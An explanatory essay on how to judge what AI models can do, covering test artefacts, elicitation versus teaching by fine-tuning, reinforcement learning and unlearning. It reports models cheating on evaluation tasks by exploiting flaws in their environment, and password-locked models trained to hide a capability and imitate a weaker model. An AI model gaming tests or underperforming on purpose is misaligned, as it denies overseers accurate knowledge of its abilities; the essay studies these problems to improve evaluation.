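A cheating run shows that the model can find and exploit a flaw in its surroundings. That can take real programming skill, and it matters for computer security. It isn't evidence that the model can do the assigned task, just as copying 57 from the prompt isn't evidence that a model can add. But it isn't evidence of inability either, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the flaw hadn't been there.

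On the performance account, counting cheating runs as failures is right if X is finishing the task within the rules. An employer who needs honest work would want that figure, 11.3 hours, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it kept to the rules. Counting the runs as successes makes sense only if X is getting the tests to pass by any means.

The conditional account favours leaving the runs out, since their output wasn't directed at the task. But doing so left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper bound of the resulting interval is nearly 900 times the lower bound. It would be better to fix the flaws and run the tasks again. Clearer instructions might also help, as METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

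METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. The latent-trait account supports this kind of inference, which uses results on other tasks in place of a robust measurement. The inference also relies on OpenAI, which supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to review METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

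### Fair tests and auxiliary demands

Failures can mislead when a test demands more than the capability it is meant to measure. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) draws on a 2020 argument by the psychologist Chaz Firestone that comparisons between people and machines should match the test conditions and allow for the limits of each. Psychologists already make such allowances for infants, who may fail a task because of poor memory or motor control. The 2024 paper adds that high accuracy doesn't establish competence either unless the test rules out shortcuts.

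Millière and Rathkopf describe a flawed comparison. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

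The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf call the extra requirements of a test "auxiliary task demands." They trace misleading failures to these demands, to interference between processes inside the model, and to limits on computation.

The format of a question is a common auxiliary demand. A tester can ask a model to reply with 1 or 2 to say which sentence is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The tester can also skip the question and check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gives better results. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding methods lowered scores in four areas, including analogical reasoning and judgments of grammar. The effect was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding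 format can therefore make a capability seem to emerge as models grow, when the improvement comes partly from handling the format better.

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, are especially likely to fail at tasks they have the capability to do. Suppose that after "23 + 34 =" a base model gives 57 a probability of 0.02 and 67 a probability of 0.005, and gives most of the rest to text that starts another exercise. It will answer correctly in only about one sample out of 50, but it gives the right sum four times the probability of that wrong one. This is evidence that the model has some information about the sum. The evidence would be stronger if 57 were more probable than every other possible sum of two two-digit numbers, because a model with no information about the sum would still rate the right answer above a single wrong one about half the time.

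It isn't always clear which demands are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capability in question. Researchers can usually measure whether a demand lowers performance, but deciding whether it is independent requires a judgment about what the capability includes. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

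Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required the models to count positions in the alphabet, which they do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. If counting is separate from reasoning by analogy, the failure is only weak evidence that the models can't reason by analogy. But if the whole point of analogy is to apply a known relation in an unfamiliar setting, keeping track of the new alphabet may be part of the task. Listing every letter's position in the prompt would test the reply. If scores recovered, the original failure was probably due to counting.

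Many language models have failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought. This is plausible, but if models are also bad at counting, as Webb and colleagues argue, the tokenizer may not be the only cause. Putting a space between the letters would normally give each its own token, so a model that still got the number wrong would probably have trouble with counting itself.

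### Interference and limits on computation

A network can also contain a working method and fail because something else interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network trained to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock face. The network first memorised its training examples and then formed a general method for adding any pair of numbers. The memorised answers continued to interfere, so its scores on new pairs stayed low until further training removed them from the network. Tests of its answers alone would have missed the method during that period.

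The third cause is a limit on how much computation the model can do before it answers. Theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation. Testers can set how many tokens a reasoning model may use to think, and the same model may fail a problem with a small limit but solve it with a larger one.

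The experimental model Huginn shows the effect without written reasoning, because testers can choose how many times it repeats its internal processing. In one question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, Huginn favoured the wrong answer, "jars". With more rounds, but the same weights and question, it came to favour "glow sticks".

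### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers at Apple started a public argument over whether limits of this kind explained a set of failures by reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player uses three pegs to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy was high with few discs and fell to zero as the number grew. The title reflects the researchers' view that the models' apparent reasoning had fundamental limits.

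The length of the solution grows very quickly. To move n discs, the player has to move n − 1 of them out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2^n − 1

The table assumes 10 tokens per move. The last column gives the probability of a perfect solution if the model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others.

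| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list the moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The models could use up to about 64,000 tokens. A full list of moves for 13 discs needs about 82,000, so no model could have written one, however well it understood the puzzle. Failures at 13 discs and above are therefore evidence about the test rather than about reasoning. Alex Lawsen made this objection in a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He also pointed out that some of the Apple team's larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models had received zero for not solving them. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one that worked.

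But the limit on output can't explain everything, because the models were already failing at ten discs. Listing the moves for ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, and even writing them twice, once while thinking and once in the answer, would take only 20,000. The Apple team also found that as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models used fewer tokens for thinking, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. One model made as many as 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about five in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The team suspected that the model had seen far more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training.

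The models' failure even when given the algorithm is the most informative of these results, because it shows that discovering the method wasn't their only difficulty. But it doesn't show that they couldn't follow the method. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong will fail almost two thirds of ten-disc puzzles, and at one in a hundred, it will fail almost all of them (last column of the table). All-or-nothing scoring turns a low error rate into a high failure rate, as exact match does with long sums.

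Lawsen's program avoids the slips but changes the task. The capability being tested was carrying out the moves, and writing code for a textbook puzzle may show only that a model remembers the code. These are different capabilities, since a person can recite the rules of long division and still make a mistake in every long calculation.

Later work in 2025 separated the explanations further. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* had models work through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so they didn't have to fit every move into one answer. They still struggled at around eight discs, but they handled solvable river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues completed the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their scaffold made fresh calls to a small language model for each move, supplied the strategy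 and current position, and used voting among repeated answers to catch mistakes.

That model could evidently choose the right next move when told the strategy, while the scaffold kept track of its progress. Most likely, the models of 2025 could follow the method for a while but couldn't get through a very long answer without mistakes. On the performance account, they couldn't solve ten discs unaided. On the conditional account, the verdict depends on whether a model that cuts its reasoning short still counts as trying.

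### Supplying the missing steps

A tester can find out which step of a task causes a model to fail by doing some of the steps for it. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, built a benchmark called CADET for this purpose. It tests multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. One of its tasks is to add up the dice in a picture. A model that misreads a die will get the wrong total even if it adds correctly.

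CADET divides ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and records which depend on which. The tester runs each dependent task under three conditions: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt, and with wrong answers to them. The average accuracy of 12 models under the first two conditions was as follows.

| Type of task | No help | Correct earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 |
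| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 |

Without help, the models did worst on the cognitive tasks. When the earlier steps were supplied, these tasks rose to second place and 54% of the errors on them disappeared, while most of the errors on spatial and temporal tasks remained. The low scores without help therefore don't show that reasoning was the models' main weakness. The step responsible for a failure often wasn't the one that looked weakest. In one task, supplying the answer to a single step raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, although the model did worse on a different step when each was tested alone.

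Wrong answers lowered accuracy on perception and spatial tasks for all 12 models, as expected, but raised it on cognitive tasks for ten of the 12. This may be because even a wrong answer comes with a question, and the list of questions shows the model how to break up the problem. If so, part of the 54% also comes from that guidance and not from correcting earlier mistakes. A fourth condition with the questions but no answers would help to separate the two. The correct condition had a further advantage because its answers sometimes came with boxes or paths drawn on the image, while the wrong answers came only as text.

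Helping the model with the earlier steps also narrows the claim that its success supports. "M can reason about this scene when told what is in it" may be true even when "M can reason about this scene" is false. The first claim is enough for someone who plans to pair the model with a better vision system, but not for someone who plans to use the model alone. In the extreme case, the evaluator supplies so much that the model only has to copy what it was given.

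### Recognising an answer and producing one

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm. For each conversation, clinicians set criteria for a good final reply, such as directing the person to a suitable crisis service, and weighted them by importance. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88.4%.

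Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of runs, apparently because of a content filter, and each empty reply scored zero. With these zeros included, it scored 0.694 overall, below the 0.716 of its successor, Fable 5.1. On the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5 scored higher, at 0.749 to 0.726. As with the filtered scores on GDPx, the overall score is the right one for judging the service, but it is misleading about which model writes better replies.

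Other omissions are harder to interpret. The median model met only 8.3% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, while one model met 84.6%. Rein and colleagues note that this shows a deployed model can meet such criteria, but not why another model doesn't. To investigate, they showed 22 of the models pairs of replies to the same conversation. In each pair, the model's own reply had missed a criterion and a clinician's reply met it. They asked the model which reply was better to send. Separately, they told it the criterion and asked which reply met it.

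One model had trouble telling even very poor replies from good ones, so they left it out of the analysis. For the other 21, they divided up the weight of the missed criteria according to the model's answers:

- For 85.0% of the weight, the model correctly picked out the clinician's reply once it knew the criterion, but didn't consider it the better message.
- For 11.0%, it preferred the clinician's reply without being told the criterion.
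- For 4.1%, it couldn't tell which reply met the criterion even when told.

So the models could nearly always apply the standard, but they seldom agreed with it. They often defended their omissions, explicitly endorsing 39.4% of those that concerned practical resources. Part of the disagreement may have been about style, since the models preferred the alternative in 34.0% of cases when it came from another model, but in only 10.4% when it came from a clinician. Either way, the original failures seem to reflect propensity more than inability, because a model that judges a disclaimer unnecessary probably wasn't trying to write one.

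That still doesn't show that these models could have written the better replies, because recognising an answer is often easier than producing it. Anyone who can multiply can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding those two factors from 8,633 alone takes much more work. Rein and colleagues therefore treat recognition as an upper bound on what a model could write.

They also tested directly whether the model could write a better reply, using 300 conversations in which it had preferred the clinician's reply and correctly named what its own lacked. They gave the model its own explanation and asked it to write the reply it would now send. The new replies met the missed criterion only 53.2% of the time. This figure may not apply to conversations in which the model lacked the right preference or diagnosis. It also comes from a single prompt, and a more explicit one might produce better results.

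As with pass@k, extra attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. A model that recognises good replies could do this for its own drafts, but in DistressBench the models usually preferred the reply that missed the criterion, so letting them choose by their own preferences could make the results worse. The developer would have to tell the model the criterion, and could then test more simply whether it can produce a good reply by putting the criterion in the original prompt and scoring the response.

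## Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches it

Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret than success after adding the criterion for a good reply to the prompt, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If a model fails a task but succeeds after a little more training, the training may have brought out a capability the model already had (elicitation) or given it a new one (teaching). Both can produce the same rise in score.

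In an appendix to OpenAI's paper on Codex, Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even if that capacity is latent. They give two conditions, either of which is sufficient. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task by prompting it, fine-tuning it on much less data than its pre-training used, editing the network directly, or using any other technique that draws on latent capabilities without adding new ones. The second is that the model is capable of some other task that requires doing this one.

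They used the definition to argue that Codex sometimes did worse than it could. Codex wrote buggier code when the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The weights were the same throughout, so the results with correct examples showed that Codex could write the better code.

The first condition works well for prompts like these, but we can't use it to determine whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught it, because we would already have to know that the fine-tuning added nothing new. The limit on data doesn't help much. If pre-training used a trillion tokens, a thousandth of that is a billion tokens, or several thousand books, and a model could learn a great deal from them. The second condition doesn't mention fine-tuning, but to apply it we would have to know that there is no other way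 to do the second task. BERT's shortcut on inference questions shows how easy it is to be wrong about that.

Some researchers don't try to distinguish revealing a capability from teaching it. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models that match images with text, and counted a capability as acquired if its score ever rose above the pretrained model's. In one test, the models had to match images with descriptions that left out the object's name. The median score was 29.9% before fine-tuning and 44.6% after the most successful kind of fine-tuning. This definition suits their purpose, which is to find out when a skill peaks during training and whether later training erodes it. But the two scores don't show whether the models learned to use such descriptions or could already use them but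 seldom did.

Harding and Sharadin avoid the circularity by defining a model partly by its parameters, so a fine-tuned model is a different model and its success is a fact about the new model. They still accept success after a small amount of fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original. Suppose a base model gets 5% of two-digit sums right, and 95% after fine-tuning on 20 worked sums. Those 20 sums are about 0.25% of the 8,100 possible pairs, so the model can't have memorised the other answers from them. Either it could already add or it had most of what it needed. The case that it could already add would be stronger if a similar model, known to lack arithmetic, needed thousands of sums to reach 95%.

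### Password-locked models

To test how well fine-tuning brings out a capability, researchers need a model that they know has the capability but doesn't show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers by fine-tuning without the password. The models' performance with the password showed how much there was to recover.

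They say that a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would get the model to exhibit it. A prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For translating single words from French, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. By this standard, every locked model possessed the hidden capability, because a password contains no information about how to write code or solve an equation.

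Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and for most tasks the weak model they imitated had 1 billion. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

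One demonstration could hardly have taught a model to program. As a rough comparison, Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the study's weak model to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems, about 380 for programming, and it still did much worse than the strong model, though its smaller size may explain part of the difference. Stronger evidence is that fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area could unlock capabilities in others, even when each area had its own password. Solutions to programming problems don't explain how to do mathematics, so this recovery must depend mostly on what the model could already do.

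Fine-tuning fell short when the demonstrations were poor or hard to imitate. In one task, the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Training on reference explanations improved its answers, but not to the level it reached with the password. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on explanations from the strong model, the gap almost disappeared, so the model already had the capability. An evaluator looking for a real hidden capability wouldn't have those explanations.

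Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below their performance with the password. Adding more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from evaluations in which a developer fine-tunes a new model on an older model's answers. They point out that Anthropic did this when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities.

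In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score highly. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs, as long as the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated rarely found a correct solution. A model locked to produce random tokens didn't improve, because it never produced an answer that scored well enough to reinforce.

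These conditions favour fine-tuning. A password is a simple switch, and the training that locked the models also taught them to give strong answers after the password, so those answers were probably easier to bring back than a capability that ordinary training had left unused. In a small experiment with simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. They still unlocked, which suggests that the main result isn't just an effect of adding the lock late.

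In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used password-locked models to compare elicitation methods. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, while putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the beginning of the model's answer both worked moderately well. Activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network while it runs, wasn't effective. An evaluator who has tried only the weaker methods therefore has less reason to conclude that a capability is missing than one who has also tried fine-tuning.

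Another approach limits how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, so nearly everything the model used must already have been in its other weights. But 400 bytes is enough for a short description of column addition. If the rest of the network could follow such a description, the training might have supplied the method, much as a prompt with full instructions would.

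### Measuring what the model learns from the examples

Counting demonstrations is a crude way to measure how much a model learned from them, since one long solution can contain more information than hundreds of multiple-choice answers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it in bits. A model's loss on an example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit. Excess description length (EDL) is

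EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n × L_test

where ℓ_i is the loss on training example i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of training examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on four examples are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits and the final test loss is 0.5, then

EDL = (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) − 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits

The sum of the losses is the length of the shortest message that conveys the four answers to someone who has the questions and an identical copy of the model, and trains that copy on each answer as it arrives. Subtracting n × L_test removes the part that would still be unpredictable after training. The remainder is information that improves predictions on new examples. If the answers are random coin flips, the loss stays at 1 bit per example, so the EDL of 100 examples is about 100 − 100 = 0 bits, even if the model later memorises them all.

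Two hypothetical models show how this could separate elicitation from teaching. Both start with a loss of 2 bits on sums and end at 0.5. The first can already add, and one example is enough to show it that the task is addition. The second can't add, and its loss stays at 2 until it has trained on 100 examples, then drops to 0.5. The table gives the EDL in bits, with the average per example in brackets.

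| Training examples | Model that can already add | Model that has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (1.5) | 0 (0) |
| 50 | 1.5 (0.03) | 0 (0) |
| 100 | 1.5 (0.015) | 150 (1.5) |
| 200 | 1.5 (0.0075) | 150 (0.75) |

Both models make the same improvement, but the second needs 100 times as much information to make it. The average for the model that can already add falls from the start, because every example after the first is redundant, while the other model's average rises before it falls. Donoway and colleagues associate the first pattern with elicitation and the second with teaching.

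Real learning is less abrupt, but they give a reason to expect the average to rise when a task has many parts. Suppose a model has to see each of the 100 sums of two single digits before it can add reliably, and each training example contains one of them at random. The model will need about 519 examples, on average, to see all 100. Until then, each new part the model learns makes the others more useful.

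A capable model can improve a great deal from one example because it may only need to learn what the question means. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" A worked example can show which kind of answer the tester wants. If the tester also requires fixed wording, learning that wording will add to the EDL, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

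The paper previews experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with several families of models, from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The average fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited a capability and rose at first when it taught one. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill in one form, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. The earlier training cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. The researchers knew the model had the skill because they had taught it, as with a password-locked model.

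*Bits That Count* uses the same measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It reports that a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information. These results make the Codex definition more useful, because "a little fine-tuning" can now be measured by how much information about the task it supplies, rather than only as a small share of the pre-training data.

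Still, a bit count depends on the training procedure as well as the model. In the example above, suppose a lower learning rate made the first model's loss fall evenly from 2 to 0.5 over 100 examples. Its EDL would then be about 76 bits instead of 1.5, and its average EDL per example would double between 50 and 100 examples, as if the model were being taught. Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks. Running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and on one known to lack it would also help.

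The measure can also miss a rare skill. If training teaches a rule that saves 1 bit per question on 5% of the test questions, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. An evaluator interested in one dangerous skill should therefore measure EDL on questions that need that skill. A low EDL shows that the model needed little information from the examples, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a general method or recalls memorised answers.

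### What the model could already produce

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one by what the model could produce before the training. They call the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a given budget its "accessible support". Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability. Without a limit, the set would contain almost everything, and training would hardly ever count as creating a capability.

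They distinguish four situations:

- The model already gives the desired answer under ordinary sampling, and training makes it more consistent.
- The answer is rare but turns up if the model makes enough attempts.
- The model could reach the answer only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling practically never gets there.
- The model gives the answer no probability at all, and training can't begin without new information.

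The first two are elicitation. Li and Liu treat the third as creation if something helps the model through the steps, such as a search procedure, feedback on intermediate steps or a new tool. In the fourth, creating the capability requires new information or a different learning process.

Their mathematics shows how elicitation can look like creation. Many reinforcement learning methods reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. For two answers a and b, the best trade-off satisfies

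q(a)/q(b) = [p(a)/p(b)] × exp((R_a − R_b)/β)

where p is the probability before training, q is the probability after it, R is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives the right answer one time in 1,000, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If β is 0.2, the right answer's share rises to 13%. If β is 0.1, it rises to 96%. A capability that seems to come from nowhere may therefore be a rare success that training made common. To check, one can sample the original model many more times.

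Whether training creates a capability also depends on the budget, meaning the number of attempts the model is allowed. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, but only a 1% chance in ten. The same training could then count as elicitation at a budget of 1,000 and as creation at a budget of ten. Li and Liu accept this and say that their concept has no unique estimator. The dependence does no harm if researchers report the budget, although it does seem odd that a training run's effect on a model should depend on how many samples somebody else can draw. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs to think about budgets anyway.

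Password-locked models are a harder case. Without the password, a locked model may almost never produce a correct solution, however often someone samples it, but a single demonstration can restore most of its performance. A definition whose budget covers only sampling therefore implies that the demonstration created the capability, which is clearly wrong because the model had it all along. Li and Liu can avoid this result because they also allow a budget for optimisation, which could include training on one demonstration. But then we need to know how much training the budget may include before the training starts to teach the capability, which the Codex definition left open. EDL handles this case better because the amount of information in one demonstration has a clear upper limit.

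Li and Liu's position paper has no experiments, so its main contribution is to clarify what would count as evidence. They argue that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always elicit existing capabilities, because demonstrations from a stronger model can give a weaker one solutions it would never have found. They also argue that reinforcement learning doesn't always create new capabilities, because it may only make a model repeat its own best answers more often.

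### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Developers have greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer. In 2025, Yue and colleagues questioned whether this training gave models any reasoning ability that the base model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* reports that, in their results, the trained models did better than their base models with a few attempts per problem but worse with many. The base models could evidently solve some problems that the trained models no longer could.

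An imaginary test with two problems shows how this can happen. The first two columns give the chance of success on a single attempt, and pass@k is the average chance of at least one success in k attempts.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Training nearly triples the single-attempt score by making the model much more reliable on A. But it also makes success on B much rarer, so the base model scores far higher when each model gets 256 attempts. On Li and Liu's account, the training elicited a capability on A and made success on B very unlikely even with 256 attempts.

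Reinforcement learning probably works mainly with what a model can already do, because the checker has nothing to reward if the model never produces a correct solution. This happened to the password-locked models that started from random tokens.

However, success at large k is weak evidence of reasoning if the answers are easy to guess, as they were in Dragoi and colleagues' set of problems with only 30 distinct answers. Some of a base model's apparent ability to catch up may be lucky guessing. Reliability can also matter more than occasional success. In Dragoi and colleagues' other tests, reinforcement learning greatly raised the share of problems that a model had at least an 80% chance of solving. On the performance account with a threshold of 80%, the model gained the capability to solve those extra problems, even if it could already have solved them given thousands of attempts.

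Several replies to Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Yuan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and others reported substantial gains in pass@k, often on artificial tasks where they could separate the individual skills from the combination. The paper agrees with these replies and offers a simple explanation. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%. The model seems to gain a new capability, although it has only become better at each step.

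To test this, the researchers invented four small systems of algebra, with operations disguised as things like knitting instructions and the rotors of a cipher machine. During training, the models saw only problems with a single operation, but the test problems had two to five. Of the test problems that a base model had failed on all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Success on whole problems also tended to follow the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

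This is good evidence that training on simple problems can make harder ones solvable. It also answers part of the argument that a checker has nothing to reward. In the five-step example, a model that makes eight attempts has only a 2% chance of solving the whole problem at least once, but a 94% chance of getting any given step right at least once. Training on the steps can therefore succeed where training on the whole problem would rarely produce a correct answer to reward.

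But the experiment doesn't show that the base models were unable to solve the harder problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats failure on all 128 attempts as a lack of the capability. A model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 128 about 73% of the time, but would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. On Li and Liu's account, the same training result could count as creating a capability with a budget of 128 attempts and eliciting one with a budget of 1,024. The jump also has the same cause as the jumps in exact-match scores that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, since steady improvement in each part produces a sharp rise in the chance of getting every part right.

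The two sides disagree more about which task they mean than about what happened. The models could already do the individual steps to some extent, and training made them better at those steps. Reliably solving a whole five-step problem was new. A researcher can report both facts by giving the base model's success rate on each step and on the whole problem, along with the number of attempts. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly kept their earlier abilities.

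EDL can't settle the dispute yet, because Donoway and colleagues developed it only for supervised fine-tuning. A more practical experiment follows from Li and Liu's advice about fair comparisons. Researchers could sample the base model many times, keep its rare correct solutions, and fine-tune the base model on those alone. If the fine-tuned model matched the one trained by reinforcement learning, researchers would have little reason to think that reinforcement learning had added anything the base model couldn't already produce. If it fell well short, the reason might be that the reinforcement-learning model reached some solutions only as its steps became more reliable.

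### Removed capabilities and absent ones

The same problem arises when a developer tries to remove a capability. A model that no longer does something may have lost the capability or may only have stopped showing it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) experimented on small, well-understood tasks and found cases in which fine-tuning had added what they call a wrapper around a capability from pre-training. Removing the wrapper or training the model to forget it "revived" the capability, as they put it, and the model did well on the original task again.

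Unlearning methods are meant to go further and erase particular knowledge from a trained model. If fine-tuning the model on the erased material quickly restores its performance, the knowledge may have survived, or the model may have learned it again. In 2024, Deeb and Roger avoided this ambiguity by retraining models on some of the erased facts and testing them on others that could not be inferred from the first group.

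Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget 100 people's birthdays. A tester fine-tunes the model on 80 of them and asks for the other 20. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the information would get about one in 365 right. If it gets all 20 right, it has produced about 170 bits of information (20 × log₂ 365) that the fine-tuning couldn't have given it, so the birthdays must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger tested current unlearning methods this way and found that models recovered most of their earlier accuracy on facts learned in pre-training.

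This is a cleaner test than most available for skills, because a model can't work out one person's birthday from 20 others, whereas 20 sums may help it work out how to add. The nearest equivalent for a skill is the experiment in which training on programming demonstrations restored a model's mathematical ability, because that training also left out what the model later produced.

If removal tends to leave the knowledge in place, a developer can try to prevent the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. These models resisted attempts to add the knowledge by fine-tuning for much longer than models protected by existing methods applied after pre-training. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning had to teach the filtered models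 the knowledge but only elicit it from the others. The result also fits *Bits That Count*, which reports a large gap in information between teaching and elicitation, although resistance to fine-tuning isn't a measurement in bits.

Filtering did not stop the models from using the information when someone put it in the prompt. They lacked certain facts but kept the general ability to read and apply them. By Greenblatt and colleagues' standard, a prompt containing those facts would be like the French–English dictionary, so success with it would show only that the model and the right documents together have the capability. An attacker with a search engine may be able to find those documents.

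## Capability as a mechanism inside the network

Researchers know what a model never learned if they filtered its training data, but for most models they don't know this, and testing the model's answers can't always reveal it. On the mechanistic account, a model can add if it contains an internal process that computes sums, so the obvious test is to look for that process.

Looking inside a network matters because different processes can give the same answers. For example, a model could answer two-digit addition problems from a stored table of sums or by working them out. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that this is true of any finite task, because a look-up table that pairs each input with its output can always give the same answers.

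Yetman gives the example of Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, a trip she has never made from where she is. Whether she succeeds does not show whether she had a map. She could succeed by using one, by trying every road until she found the school, or through a habit of turning right when lost. She could also fail with a perfect map if there were roadworks on every route.

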